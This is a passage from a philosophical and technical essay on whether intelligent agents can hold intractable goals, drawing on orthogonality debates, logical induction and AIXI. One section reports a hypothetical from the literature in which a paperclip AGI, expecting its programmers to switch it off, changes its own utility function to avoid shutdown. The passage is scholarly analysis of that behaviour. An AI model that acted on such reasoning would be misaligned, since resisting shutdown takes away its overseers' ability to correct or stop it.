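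The best support for the claim that an intelligent agent would drop a goal comes from goals based on a confused idea of the world. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven does not exist. According to the paper, the AI might decide that its goal was incoherent and abandon it completely. An AI that wanted to maximise phlogiston could face a similar problem. Warmth can be redefined as the motion of particles, but phlogiston has no equally obvious successor. Early chemists believed that a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold, when in fact the flame has used up much of the oxygen. On learning this, the AI could decide that it had really wanted air with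 little oxygen all along, or that it had wanted nothing at all.

An intractable goal need not rest on a mistake about the world, as goals about heaven and phlogiston do. An agent that learns why nobody can compute many digits of Ω also learns that Ω is a definite number. It still knows exactly what it would be to have the digits, so it has no reason to reinterpret its goal. The goal of writing a program that correctly determines whether every program stops is closer to phlogiston, since Turing proved that no such program exists. Even then, the agent understands what it cannot have. It would value a program that is right about most cases only if its utility function gives credit for partial success.

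### Reflecting on the goal

An intelligent agent might give up an unattainable goal simply because it thought about the goal and saw that it was a bad one to have. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give a reason to expect such reflection. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence of the human sort, which can also think about goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do, so an intellect that greatly exceeds the human one should also be able to rethink its goals.

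Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that is superintelligent at the board game Go. Those who fear such a program expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. They think it is arbitrary to assume that the program would reach the first two conclusions but not these.

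They are mainly concerned with ethics and do not give unattainability as a reason to revise a goal. But one could easily add that a goal nobody can achieve is not worth having. This conclusion seems much easier for a machine to reach than a moral one, because it requires no sympathy for anyone, and an agent that is good at planning will already know which of its goals are hopeless.

In one analogy, instrumental intelligence is a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence is a commander who sees the whole battlefield and may withdraw from a battle in order to win the war. The commander gives up a goal intelligently, but winning the battle was only a means to winning the war, so the example doesn't show anyone giving up a final goal. For that, we would have to ask what the commander would do if winning the war were the only thing she cared about and she saw that it was lost.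 A real commander would surrender to save lives, which shows that she also cared about something other than winning.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent needs a criterion to decide whether one goal is better than another. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead still has the goal of making paperclips, so it will judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. Its present goal will usually lead to more. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and might sometimes do so, but he expects it to revise them rarely or never, apart from some special cases involving other agents.

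The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an intelligent paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. He could say the same about a machine that drops its goal on finding it unattainable. Such a machine would have wanted the digits of Ω only if it could get them.

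This reply risks making the claim that final goals are stable unfalsifiable, because one can redescribe any change of final goal in the same way. One can avoid this by looking at how the agent is built before its goal changes. If something in the agent already compares goals by a deeper standard, the redescription is accurate. Otherwise, those who expect the agent to drop its goal have to explain what would make it do so.

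Defenders of this argument might appeal to a fact about which goals are worth having that does not depend on what any agent wants. Häggström concedes that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, leaves some issues unsettled. For intractable goals, though, the realist would need a rather unusual fact, namely that it is objectively wrong, or at least objectively pointless, to keep wanting what one cannot have. Knowing this would also have to be enough to change what an agent wants. Many people long for someone who has died, and few would say that this longing is a mistake greater intelligence would correct.

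### Changing a goal to influence other agents

In some of Häggström's special cases, a superintelligent agent changes its final goal. In one, a more powerful AI that can read a paperclip maximiser's code orders it to start valuing ecosystems. The more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and promises to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

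Miller and colleagues develop this into a general challenge to the orthogonality thesis. They describe a paperclip-maximising AGI (artificial general intelligence) that expects its programmers to turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would not believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was out of danger. It therefore changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This serves its original goal, because an AGI that survives and cares partly about paperclips will make more of them than one that is switched off.

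How much an AGI would modify its goals depends on its environment. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it has no reason to make such bargains, and Miller and colleagues think the orthogonality thesis then holds in full. If a few other agents are powerful enough to matter, it will probably modify its goals to some extent. In a fiercely competitive environment, where any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies, each agent gains resources by giving more weight to whatever makes others treat it well. Unless the agents can agree on a limit, the survivors keep almost nothing of their original goals. Miller and colleagues conclude that not every combination of intelligence and final goals is possible in every environment, although each combination may be possible in some environment.

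In each case the agent changes its goal because other agents can see at least part of its utility function and will treat it differently as a result. Unattainability is not the reason, and paperclips are attainable. Apart from the example about heaven, when Miller and colleagues discuss something close to an unattainable goal, they conclude that the agent need not give it up. They imagine an AGI that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the AGI has settled the conjecture, half of its goal can never matter again. They say that it would still have no need to delete that half, unless it wanted to save memory.

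An agent with an intractable goal might still give it up to reassure others. Suppose a superintelligence wants both the digits of Ω and paperclips, and its neighbours fear it will turn their planets into computers. It could reassure them by visibly giving up its interest in Ω. It would lose very little, because it expects to make almost no progress with the digits anyway, and it could then make its paperclips in peace. An agent with several goals might well trade away a hopeless one first. An agent that wants only the digits has no such reason to give up its goal, so its neighbours would have to offer it a better chance of finding them.

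### Keeping the goal, judged by the goal

The agent in Armstrong's footnote has the goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule of classical logic that allows one to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". It keeps this goal even after seeing what the task involves. Armstrong calls this "a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence to have", and notes that mathematicians have occasionally tried to prove classical logic inconsistent. But he does not explain why an agent would keep the goal after seeing a proof that classical logic is consistent.

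One can supply an explanation by working out what dropping the goal would achieve. Suppose an agent has a single goal, and that attaining it is worth V and anything else is worth 0. If the agent keeps the goal, it has a probability *p* of attaining it. If it drops the goal, it will stop trying, so suppose that the probability falls to 0. Judged by the goal it has now,

$$EU(\text{keep}) = pV, \qquad EU(\text{drop}) = 0$$

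Keeping the goal is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only one in a trillion. Dropping the goal would save the agent a lot of fruitless work, but the agent has no use for the time saved. If the outcome might also come about without the agent's help, with probability *q*, then keeping the goal is worth (*p* − *q*)*V* more than dropping it, and the agent should keep it as long as its efforts improve the odds at all.

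People usually gain by giving up a goal they cannot achieve, because they want many other things. Someone who gives up an impossible ambition can spend more time with her children, and may well be happier. This probably explains much of the intuition that an intelligent agent would give up a hopeless goal. But an agent with no other goal has nothing to gain from giving up, so it will devote everything it does to even a tiny chance of success.

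The case is different if the agent is certain that it will fail. An example from Arbital is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Here *p* is 0, so keeping the goal and dropping it are both worth 0.

The usual argument that agents preserve their goals does not settle this tie. Arbital illustrates that argument with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead to more deaths, which he doesn't want. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser refuses to become benevolent because there would then be fewer paperclips. In both cases, something would go worse by the agent's present standard if it changed. If the agent with the apples swallowed a pill that removed its goal, nothing would go worse by its present standard, because nothing could have gone well by that standard anyway.

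An agent that cannot achieve its only goal has no reason to drop it, because dropping the goal and keeping it are equally good by the standard of that goal. What the agent does depends on how it breaks ties. If it leaves things as they are unless it has a reason to change them, it will keep the goal. If it chooses at random among equally good options, it may delete the goal or do anything else, since every action ties with every other.

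This exact tie requires the probability of success to be exactly zero. The apples example meets that condition for anyone who understands the words "even" and "odd", but most intractable goals do not. A random guess at a thousand digits has one chance in 10^1000 of being right. Even someone who has read an impossibility proof may allow a small chance that it contains an error, provided that an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not settled.

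### Ceasing to pursue and ceasing to value

An agent with more than one goal has to divide its effort between them. Suppose it wants A, which is worth 100, and B, which is worth 1. One unit of effort, such as a day's use of all its computers, gives it a 0.001 chance of attaining A or a 0.5 chance of attaining B. The expected gains are

$$0.001 \times 100 = 0.1 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \quad\text{for B}$$

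The agent therefore works on B, although it values A a hundred times more. It has given A up in the sense that it has stopped pursuing it, but A still counts for 100 in its utility function, and the agent uses that number in the calculation that leads it to choose B.

The agent's behaviour would show that it still valued A as soon as its circumstances changed. If a discovery raised the chance of attaining A from 0.001 to 0.02 per unit of effort, the expected gain would rise to 2 and the agent would switch to A. An agent that had stopped valuing A would ignore the discovery. Even without a discovery, an agent that still valued A and had two equally good ways to pursue B would choose the one that gave it a slightly better chance of A. So when an AI model stops working on an impossible task, that alone doesn't show whether it still values success.

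A very powerful agent may return to A without any new discovery. Suppose each day's work on B has an independent 0.5 chance of succeeding, and the agent must commit its days in advance. The first day adds 0.5 to the probability of attaining B, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. Since a day spent on A is worth 0.1, the agent should spend the fourth day on A. A person with an easy goal and a nearly hopeless one may never have time for the second, but a superintelligence with a galaxy's worth of computers could soon run out of useful things to do for the easy goal. It would then put its remaining resources into the nearly hopeless one.

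An agent may still do better to delete a goal if remembering it takes resources. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will make the discovery that raises its chance of attaining A to 0.02. A unit of effort would then be worth 2 if used on A and 0.5 if used on B. Keeping A in mind is therefore worth 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 for each unit of effort the agent could redirect. If storing and consulting A took resources worth more than that, the agent would do better to forget A. Bostrom's exception for parts of a utility function that are not worth storing covers this case. It will rarely apply to a goal such as finding the first 1,000 digits of Ω, because a superintelligence needs practically no resources to store one sentence.

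But if the agent is certain that it can never achieve A, it has a reason to delete A even if storing it takes very little memory. Deleting A doesn't make A any less likely to be achieved, and it frees a little memory for B, which the agent can achieve. The more accurately the agent calculates, the more reliably it will delete A.

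## The reply that an agent can act on uncertain beliefs

The main reply to those who rule out intractable final goals is that an agent that cannot find out how well an outcome satisfies its goal can still judge which of its actions is the better bet. This reply assumes, as several of the earlier arguments do, that an agent can have sensible credences about questions it cannot answer. The art collector estimates how likely a painting is to be a Vermeer, and the agent that wants the digits of Ω estimates how likely each plan is to find them.

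### Choosing without knowing the score

Suppose an agent has to protect an archive that its owners still want to use. Design A encrypts the archive, which keeps it easy to use, but the cipher is safe only if a mathematical conjecture C is true, namely that no fast method of breaking it exists. Design B puts the archive in a vault, where it is safe whether or not C is true but awkward to use. Design A is worth 10 if C is true and 0 otherwise, design B is worth 6 either way, and the agent's credence in C is 0.8. Then

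$$EU(A) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8, \qquad EU(B) = 6$$

The agent chooses A without knowing whether A will score 10 or 0. It may never find out, because a thief who copies the archive may leave no trace. Its estimate can also be rough, since A is the better choice whenever the agent's credence that A will score 10 is above 0.6. Banks similarly rely on ciphers that nobody has proved secure.

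One can turn the example into a general argument about goals:

1. To pursue a goal, an agent has to choose between actions by how well they serve it.
2. To do this under uncertainty, it has to compare their expected utilities.
3. Expected utilities depend on the agent's credences about how outcomes score, and not on the true scores.
4. An agent can have credences about scores that it cannot compute.
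5. Therefore an agent can pursue a goal even if it cannot compute the score of any outcome.

If this is right, a mind can hold a goal without computing the function that the goal defines.

The agent could also try to settle C before it builds anything. Suppose this costs 1 and always succeeds. The agent would then build A if C turned out to be true and B if it turned out to be false, which has an expected utility of

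$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 - 1 = 8.2$$

This is slightly better than building A straight away. But suppose the inquiry settles C only with probability *q*, and a failure tells the agent nothing. After a failure the agent would still build A, so trying has an expected utility of

$$q(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6) + (1-q) \times 8 - 1 = 7 + 1.2q$$

This exceeds 8 only if *q* is greater than 5/6. If C is intractable, *q* is close to 0, so the agent builds A without investigating. The difficulty of C makes investigation pointless, but the agent still has a good reason to prefer one design.

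Inquiry is most useful when the agent is nearly undecided. With a credence of 0.6, both designs have an expected utility of 6. Settling C would raise this to 8.4, before subtracting the 1 unit of utility lost by trying, so the attempt is worthwhile if *q* exceeds 5/12. With a credence of 0.9, settling C would raise the expected utility only from 9 to 9.6. This gain is smaller than the loss of 1, so the attempt is never worthwhile.

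In practice, a failed inquiry often does give the agent evidence. If the agent searches for years for a way to break the cipher and finds none, it should become more confident in C. But it would still choose A, so the extra confidence has no value here. A failure would be valuable only if it might lower the agent's credence in C below 0.6.

### Why ordinary probability is not enough

The example assumes that the agent can have a credence of 0.8 in a mathematical conjecture C. Standard probability theory does not allow this if the agent's axioms prove or refute C, even if nobody has found the proof.

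Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible case, including every case where 1 + 1 = 2. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and anyone who obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning, they must have a credence of 1 in every theorem and 0 in everything that a theorem contradicts, however long the proofs are.

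These laws work well for a coin tossed out of sight, where the agent has to look to learn how it landed. But an agent could calculate a digit of π without observing anything new. Logical uncertainty is this second kind of uncertainty, about statements that logic or mathematics makes true or false but whose truth the agent has not managed to compute or prove.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least to I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker condition that limited reasoners could meet. In 1967 Ian Hacking discussed applying the requirement only once the reasoner has proved that one statement implies the other. He also wanted to weaken the usual argument for the laws of probability, which is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets certain to lose money. A bookmaker who has calculated the 87,653rd digit can do this to anyone who hasn't, so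 only someone who already knows every logical fact would be safe.

Relaxing the requirement permits a credence of 0.8 in C, but it equally permits 0.1 or 0.99. To act on its credences, an agent also needs some reason, before it has the proof, to hold these credences rather than others.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for such credences and an algorithm that meets it. They call a reasoner that meets the standard a logical inductor. Each day it receives more theorems and assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language, including sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Their algorithm produces a finite table of these probabilities each day, revising and extending the previous day's table.

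The standard treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.8 in C means anyone can buy or sell shares in C for 80 cents. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at each day's prices. The time needed to compute a trader's trades may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

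A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These are calculated by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems proved so far. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. It risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. A logical inductor must therefore raise this price.

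Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "X or Y" but prove neither X nor Y. Ten shares in X at 20 cents and ten in Y at 30 cents cost 5 dollars in total. At least one of the sentences must be true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even though the axioms don't prove which ones pay.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why this feature matters. If a share paid out only when someone proved the sentence, its price would measure how likely the sentence was to be provable. An unprovable sentence and its negation should then both have a price of 0. Logical induction instead values shares in every consistent assignment of truth values, so it can give both sentences positive prices that add up to 1.

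Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor using the fact that every trader has prices at which it would not trade. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices that this combined trader cannot exploit. They prove that any market meeting the standard has many of the properties one would want in a reasoner. For example, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, a logical inductor comes to have a credence of about 10 per cent that such a digit is a 7. If it has a credence of 80 per cent in many sentences from a series of provable or refutable ones, about 80 per cent of those sentences turn out to be true, provided that the proportion settles down.

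These results help address the point by van Rooij, Wright and colleagues that approximating an intractable function is often as hard as computing it exactly. An agent can have sensible credences even when it has no hope of getting close to the correct answer. For example, a credence of 10 per cent in a true claim about π is not close to the truth, but it is a sensible basis for a bet because no efficient strategy could reliably do better.

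Logical inductors also have useful beliefs about whether programs stop. Suppose someone can quickly write out an endless list of programs that all stop eventually, though some would take longer than the age of the universe. A logical inductor learns to be confident that each program will stop, long before anyone could finish running it. It likewise learns to expect that programs that provably never stop will run forever.

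The hardest cases are programs that run forever but cannot be proved to do so. The inductor never becomes certain that such a program will run forever, but it learns not to expect the program to stop within any length of time that an algorithm could calculate. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because the inductor assigns credences and does not answer every question correctly.

An agent that is part of its world also has to form beliefs about itself. lsusr pointed out that a world model cannot, in general, predict its own outputs. Garrabrant and colleagues consider an extreme case, a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's credence in it on a certain day is below 80 per cent. Over a series of such sentences, the inductor's credences approach 80 per cent so closely that traders cannot tell whether a given credence will be below 80 per cent. An agent can therefore have stable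 credences about itself without predicting itself perfectly.

### Estimating a quantity that nobody has computed

To compare actions, an agent needs expected utilities as well as credences in single sentences. Suppose the utility X of an action's outcome lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a computation too long to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues estimate such a quantity by asking how likely it is to exceed each of *k* evenly spaced thresholds, and taking the average:

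$$\mathbb{E}_k(X) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} P\left(X > \tfrac{i}{k}\right)$$

With four thresholds, an agent might be certain that X is above 0, and have credences of 0.8 that it is above 0.25, 0.5 that it is above 0.5, and 0.1 that it is above 0.75. The estimate is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.6. If another action has an estimated utility of 0.45, the agent should choose the first action.

The average over thresholds always stays between 0 and 1. Dividing the range into intervals, multiplying each by the credence that X falls within it, and adding up the results could give an estimate above 1, because a reasoner that has not yet noticed that X has only one value may be confident of several intervals at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the inductor adds a threshold each day, its estimate of any such quantity converges. The method also works for quantities with other fixed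 bounds, but unbounded utilities can make expectations diverge.

A goal may also depend on a statement that is independent of the agent's axioms. A logical inductor's credence in such a statement approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of the statement kept falling towards 0, a trader with one dollar could buy one share for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25 cents, the next for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares without spending more than its dollar. Since no theorem refutes the statement, every share could always turn out to be worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains would therefore have no limit, and it would exploit the market. A trader that sold shares would do the same if the price rose towards 1.

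This result concerns only the limit. On a particular day, an inductor may have a credence of 0 or 1 in an independent statement. It would still be a logical inductor if one set all its prices to 0 on the 23rd day, because the prices on a few days don't let any trader make unlimited gains. The standard also doesn't determine which number between 0 and 1 the credence approaches.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a minimum for the limit, which is higher for statements that a short program can produce. No short program produces the first 1,000 digits of Ω, so the minimum for the correct string is about the chance of guessing it blindly, apart from a constant factor. That minimum is still above 0, so an agent that wanted the digits and reasoned this way would never completely rule out the correct string. Its credence in any wrong string that the axioms cannot refute would also be above 0 in the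 limit.

Provably impossible goals are different. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a logical inductor's credence that any proposed program can do this falls towards 0. An agent that relied only on these credences would come ever closer to the exact tie between keeping and dropping a hopeless goal. Doubting the proof would avoid the tie, but a logical inductor treats its list of theorems as correct, so the agent would need a separate credence that the proof checker had made a mistake.

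Logical induction is a theoretical result, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to reach good credences. It also doesn't choose which questions to think about, so the agent with the archive could not use it to decide whether to put any resources into investigating C. A superintelligence might therefore still have poor credences when it has to act. But the result does show that an algorithm can have principled credences about questions that no algorithm can always answer.

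### Preferences over events

To calculate expected utility, an agent multiplies its credence in each outcome by that outcome's score, U(w). If nothing can compute these scores, the agent seems unable to calculate expected utility, even if its credences are good.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski questions whether an agent needs such scores in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues against a view he calls "reductive utility" while staying close to standard expected utility theory. In the alternative, an agent has preferences over events and does not need a computable score for each complete possible world. An event is anything that may or may not happen, such as rain tomorrow, and leaves most details of the world open.

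The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory of this kind. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, gives its central condition on preferences. If events A and B cannot both happen and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must come between them, worse than A but better than B. Expected values satisfy this condition, because the value of "A or B" is then a weighted average:

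$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

One can get such preferences by scoring every complete world and averaging the scores, but the condition refers only to events. In Bolker's axiomatic version of the theory, one can keep dividing events into smaller ones without ever reaching a complete world.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button at least once in an endless future. It values this event at 1 and nobody ever pressing the button at 0. No algorithm can compute this score for every possible complete history. If nobody had pressed the button in the first million years, the algorithm could not yet return 0, because somebody might press it the next day. The agent can still prefer one event to the other and act on that preference. If it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a certain machine will ever press the button, it values leaving the job to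 that machine at 0.3 and can compare this with its other options.

This makes it unnecessary to score worlds, but the probabilities of events can be uncomputable too. Suppose the machine generates a program by tossing a coin for each bit and presses the button if the program stops. The agent can calculate the chance that the machine will press the button by any given date, but the chance that it will ever do so is Ω, the constant whose digits are hard to find. An agent choosing between this machine and an alternative worth 0.5 only has to judge whether Ω is more or less than 0.5, and it can have a credence about that.

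An agent with limited time will sometimes break Bolker's condition, for instance because it has not noticed that two events cannot happen together. Logical inductors have the same problem, since their credences become fully consistent only in the limit. But perfect consistency is not necessary for having preferences, since humans have preferences without being perfectly consistent.

### AIXI and goals that nothing can measure

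So far the reply has described what an agent with an intractable goal could do. Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis also point to a mathematical definition of an agent that can have almost any goal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that receives observations and rewards from its environment and tries to maximise its total reward. It considers an enormous range of hypotheses about the environment, including every environment that a program could simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight. It then follows the best policy on average:

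$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here ν ranges over the hypotheses, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν, and V is the total reward the agent can expect from policy π if ν is true.

Armstrong uses AIXI, an idealised reward-maximiser, to argue that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist in theory. He also imagines asking a similar super-agent, which could not itself exist in the real world, to design an AI that could exist there and would pursue the same goal. If the super-agent could succeed, such an AI is possible.

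Because AIXI needs a reward signal, the argument covers only measurable goals, which leaves out many of the disputed ones. To reward an agent for finding the digits of Ω, a device would have to recognise the correct digits, so it would already contain the answer. No device could give the right reward for a program that determines whether any given program stops. The thought experiment about the real-world AI doesn't avoid this restriction, because the super-agent also needs a reward signal to have the goal.

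Arbital also appeals to formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and can optimise any given goal. It adds that there is no known reason why a realistic version of such an agent could exist for human happiness but not for paperclips. There may be such a reason for intractable goals, because the larger agent succeeds by doing calculations that no realistic agent could do. A realistic agent might have the same goal, but it could not achieve it as well.

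Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that AIXI is not computable even in the limit. An algorithm computes a quantity in the limit if it keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The running total that rises towards Ω is an example. An algorithm can find, in the limit, a policy whose expected reward is within some small amount ε of the best possible, but no algorithm can find one and stop. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that agents that seek information instead of reward also have nearly optimal policies that an algorithm can compute in the limit, provided that the agents plan only a finite distance ahead.

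AIXI's goal is easy to check, because its reward arrives as a number that it only has to read, but AIXI is uncomputable because of how it predicts its environment and chooses the best policy. If an agent had to be able to compute its best action to have a goal, AIXI could not have any goal, even maximising a number on a screen.

Armstrong calls AIXI the best possible reward-maximiser in theory, but this depends on the programming language used to decide which hypotheses are simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples in which a bad choice of language makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Judged by a different language, AIXI's performance can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible. This is a problem with AIXI's beliefs and would arise for easy goals too, but it makes AIXI a less convincing example of a highly intelligent agent.

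*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) removes the need for a reward signal by giving AIXI a utility function that scores whole histories of actions and observations, so nothing outside the agent has to measure success. The paper proves that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to any desired precision.

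Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward for taking it at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. The agent should act at some point, but it would always earn more by waiting one step longer.

The condition allows some goals that are uncomputable in the strict sense. Suppose an agent must say at step *n* whether the *n*th program on a list of all programs ever stops. If it earns 2^(−*n*) for each correct answer, its utility function is continuous, because all the answers after step *n* are worth at most 2^(−*n*) together. Wyeth and Hutter's proof then guarantees that a best policy exists, and that policy is to answer every question correctly. If the agent instead earned 1 for a perfect record and 0 otherwise, its utility function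 would not be continuous, because a mistake at any step, however late, would remove the whole reward. Answering everything correctly would still be the best policy, but the proof would not cover this case.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that if an algorithm can approximate both the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, by producing estimates that rise towards them, then an algorithm can approximate the value of the best policy in the same way. Some of AIXI's hypotheses eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Wyeth and Hutter treat such a gap as ignorance about what happens next and assume the worst, which makes the approximation possible. Other researchers have often treated it as a chance that the agent dies.

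The utility function for the list of programs does not meet the theorem's condition. If the agent correctly says that a program stops, running the program for long enough will confirm it, but if the agent correctly says that a program never stops, there may be no moment at which one can add the credit. A best policy exists, but this theorem gives no way to approximate its value.

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory, and it supports the reply only in part. Their agent has no logical uncertainty about its goal, because its definition selects the policy with the highest value as if the utility of every history were already known. An agent that was unsure whether a program stops would have to estimate utility, which AIXI never does. Logical inductors make such estimates, but they do not choose actions.

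A logical inductor could estimate the utility of each available policy, and the agent could follow the policy with the highest estimate. But the agent would have to act on a particular day, when the estimates might still be bad. The agent would also have to consider what would happen if it took an action that it could prove it would not take, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how a logical inductor should reason about such impossible cases.

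## Why checking an outcome and attaining it are different problems

The objection that an agent cannot evaluate or achieve an intractable goal runs two difficulties together. To check an outcome is to establish whether, or how far, it satisfies the goal. To attain a goal is to bring about an outcome that satisfies it, whether or not anyone can confirm this. AIXI only has to read its reward, although no algorithm can compute its best policy, so a goal can be easy to check and hard to attain. The reverse also happens, and some goals are easy or hard in both ways:

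| | Easy to attain | Hard to attain |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | A box of 32 paperclips | A file with a given SHA-512 hash |
| **Hard to check** | A long string of bits that no much shorter program prints | The first 1,000 digits of Ω |

A factory can fill a box with 32 paperclips, and anyone can count them. The digits of Ω are hard both to find and to check. If a proposed string is too low, the seeker's running total will eventually pass it and show that it is wrong. If the string is too high, the total will never reach it, but the seeker cannot distinguish this from a total that has not reached it yet. Even when the total matches the correct string, the seeker cannot confirm the answer, because it does not know whether the total will rise enough to change the digits.

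A small change to a goal can make it much harder to check. Suppose a driver wants a round trip of less than 300 km that visits every address on a list. He can check any proposed trip by adding up the distances. If he wants the shortest trip, adding up the distances doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. He would have to rule out every other trip, and nobody knows a way to do this quickly for every list of addresses. But if the shortest trip is 299 km and the next shortest is 301 km, the 299 km trip is the only one that satisfies either goal.

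### Easy to check, hard to attain

Suppose an agent wants a file whose SHA-512 hash consists of 512 zeros. Anyone can check a file in a fraction of a second by computing its hash. (The goal in Arbital's example is harder to check, because the agent would have to hash a record of the whole universe.) But the best known way to find such a file is to try one after another. Cryptographers have looked for a shortcut and not found one, though nobody has proved that none exists. Each file has a 1 in 2^512 chance of working, so the search would take more than 10^154 tries on average. If a billion computers had each tested a billion files a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested only about 4 × 10^35 by now.

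The agent can still make progress if its utility function gives credit for near misses. About one hash in 2^40 begins with 40 zeros, so 2^40 tries (roughly a trillion) should produce one with about that many. A single graphics card can do this in less than an hour. Each further zero doubles the work, so a thousand times as much computing power adds only about ten zeros. Bitcoin miners earn money by trying enormous numbers of inputs to a similar function until one gives a hash with enough leading zeros.

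An agent that gets one point for each leading zero would therefore have plenty to do and would end up with perhaps 100 points out of 512. An agent that gets credit only for all 512 zeros has a 1 in 2^472 chance of succeeding in a trillion tries. Both agents want the same perfect file and check it in the same way, but only the first can expect to earn any credit.

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more familiar example. Someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks another person to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this. A number that misses one of the primes by 2 does not divide the product, so a close guess is no use to anyone who wants the factors.

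Partial success is sometimes easy up to a certain point and then suddenly becomes very hard. Suppose a caterer makes a yes-or-no decision about each of several hundred dishes. Each guest has three wishes about different dishes, such as "olives, no fish, or chocolate cake", and will be content if at least one is met. The problem of satisfying as many guests as possible is called MAX-3SAT. The caterer can check a menu by going down the guest list and counting how many guests would be content.

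If the caterer tosses a coin for every dish, a guest will be disappointed only if all three wishes fail, which has a probability of 1/8, so on average 700 out of 800 guests will be content. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that doing reliably better than 7/8 is NP-hard, even for guest lists where some menu would satisfy everyone. An efficient method that always satisfied, say, 88 per cent of the guests on such lists could therefore be turned into an efficient method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

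Håstad's result applies to guarantees that hold for every possible guest list, and a good program would do much better on many real ones. On the worst lists, even a superintelligence might do no better than flipping a coin, though it could still tell immediately which of two menus satisfied more guests.

A goal can even be impossible to attain but trivial to check. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Anyone who accepts his proof can reject a program claimed to do this without reading its code.

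### Hard to check, easy to attain

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A string with no pattern has a complexity close to its length, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than one that contains a copy of it.

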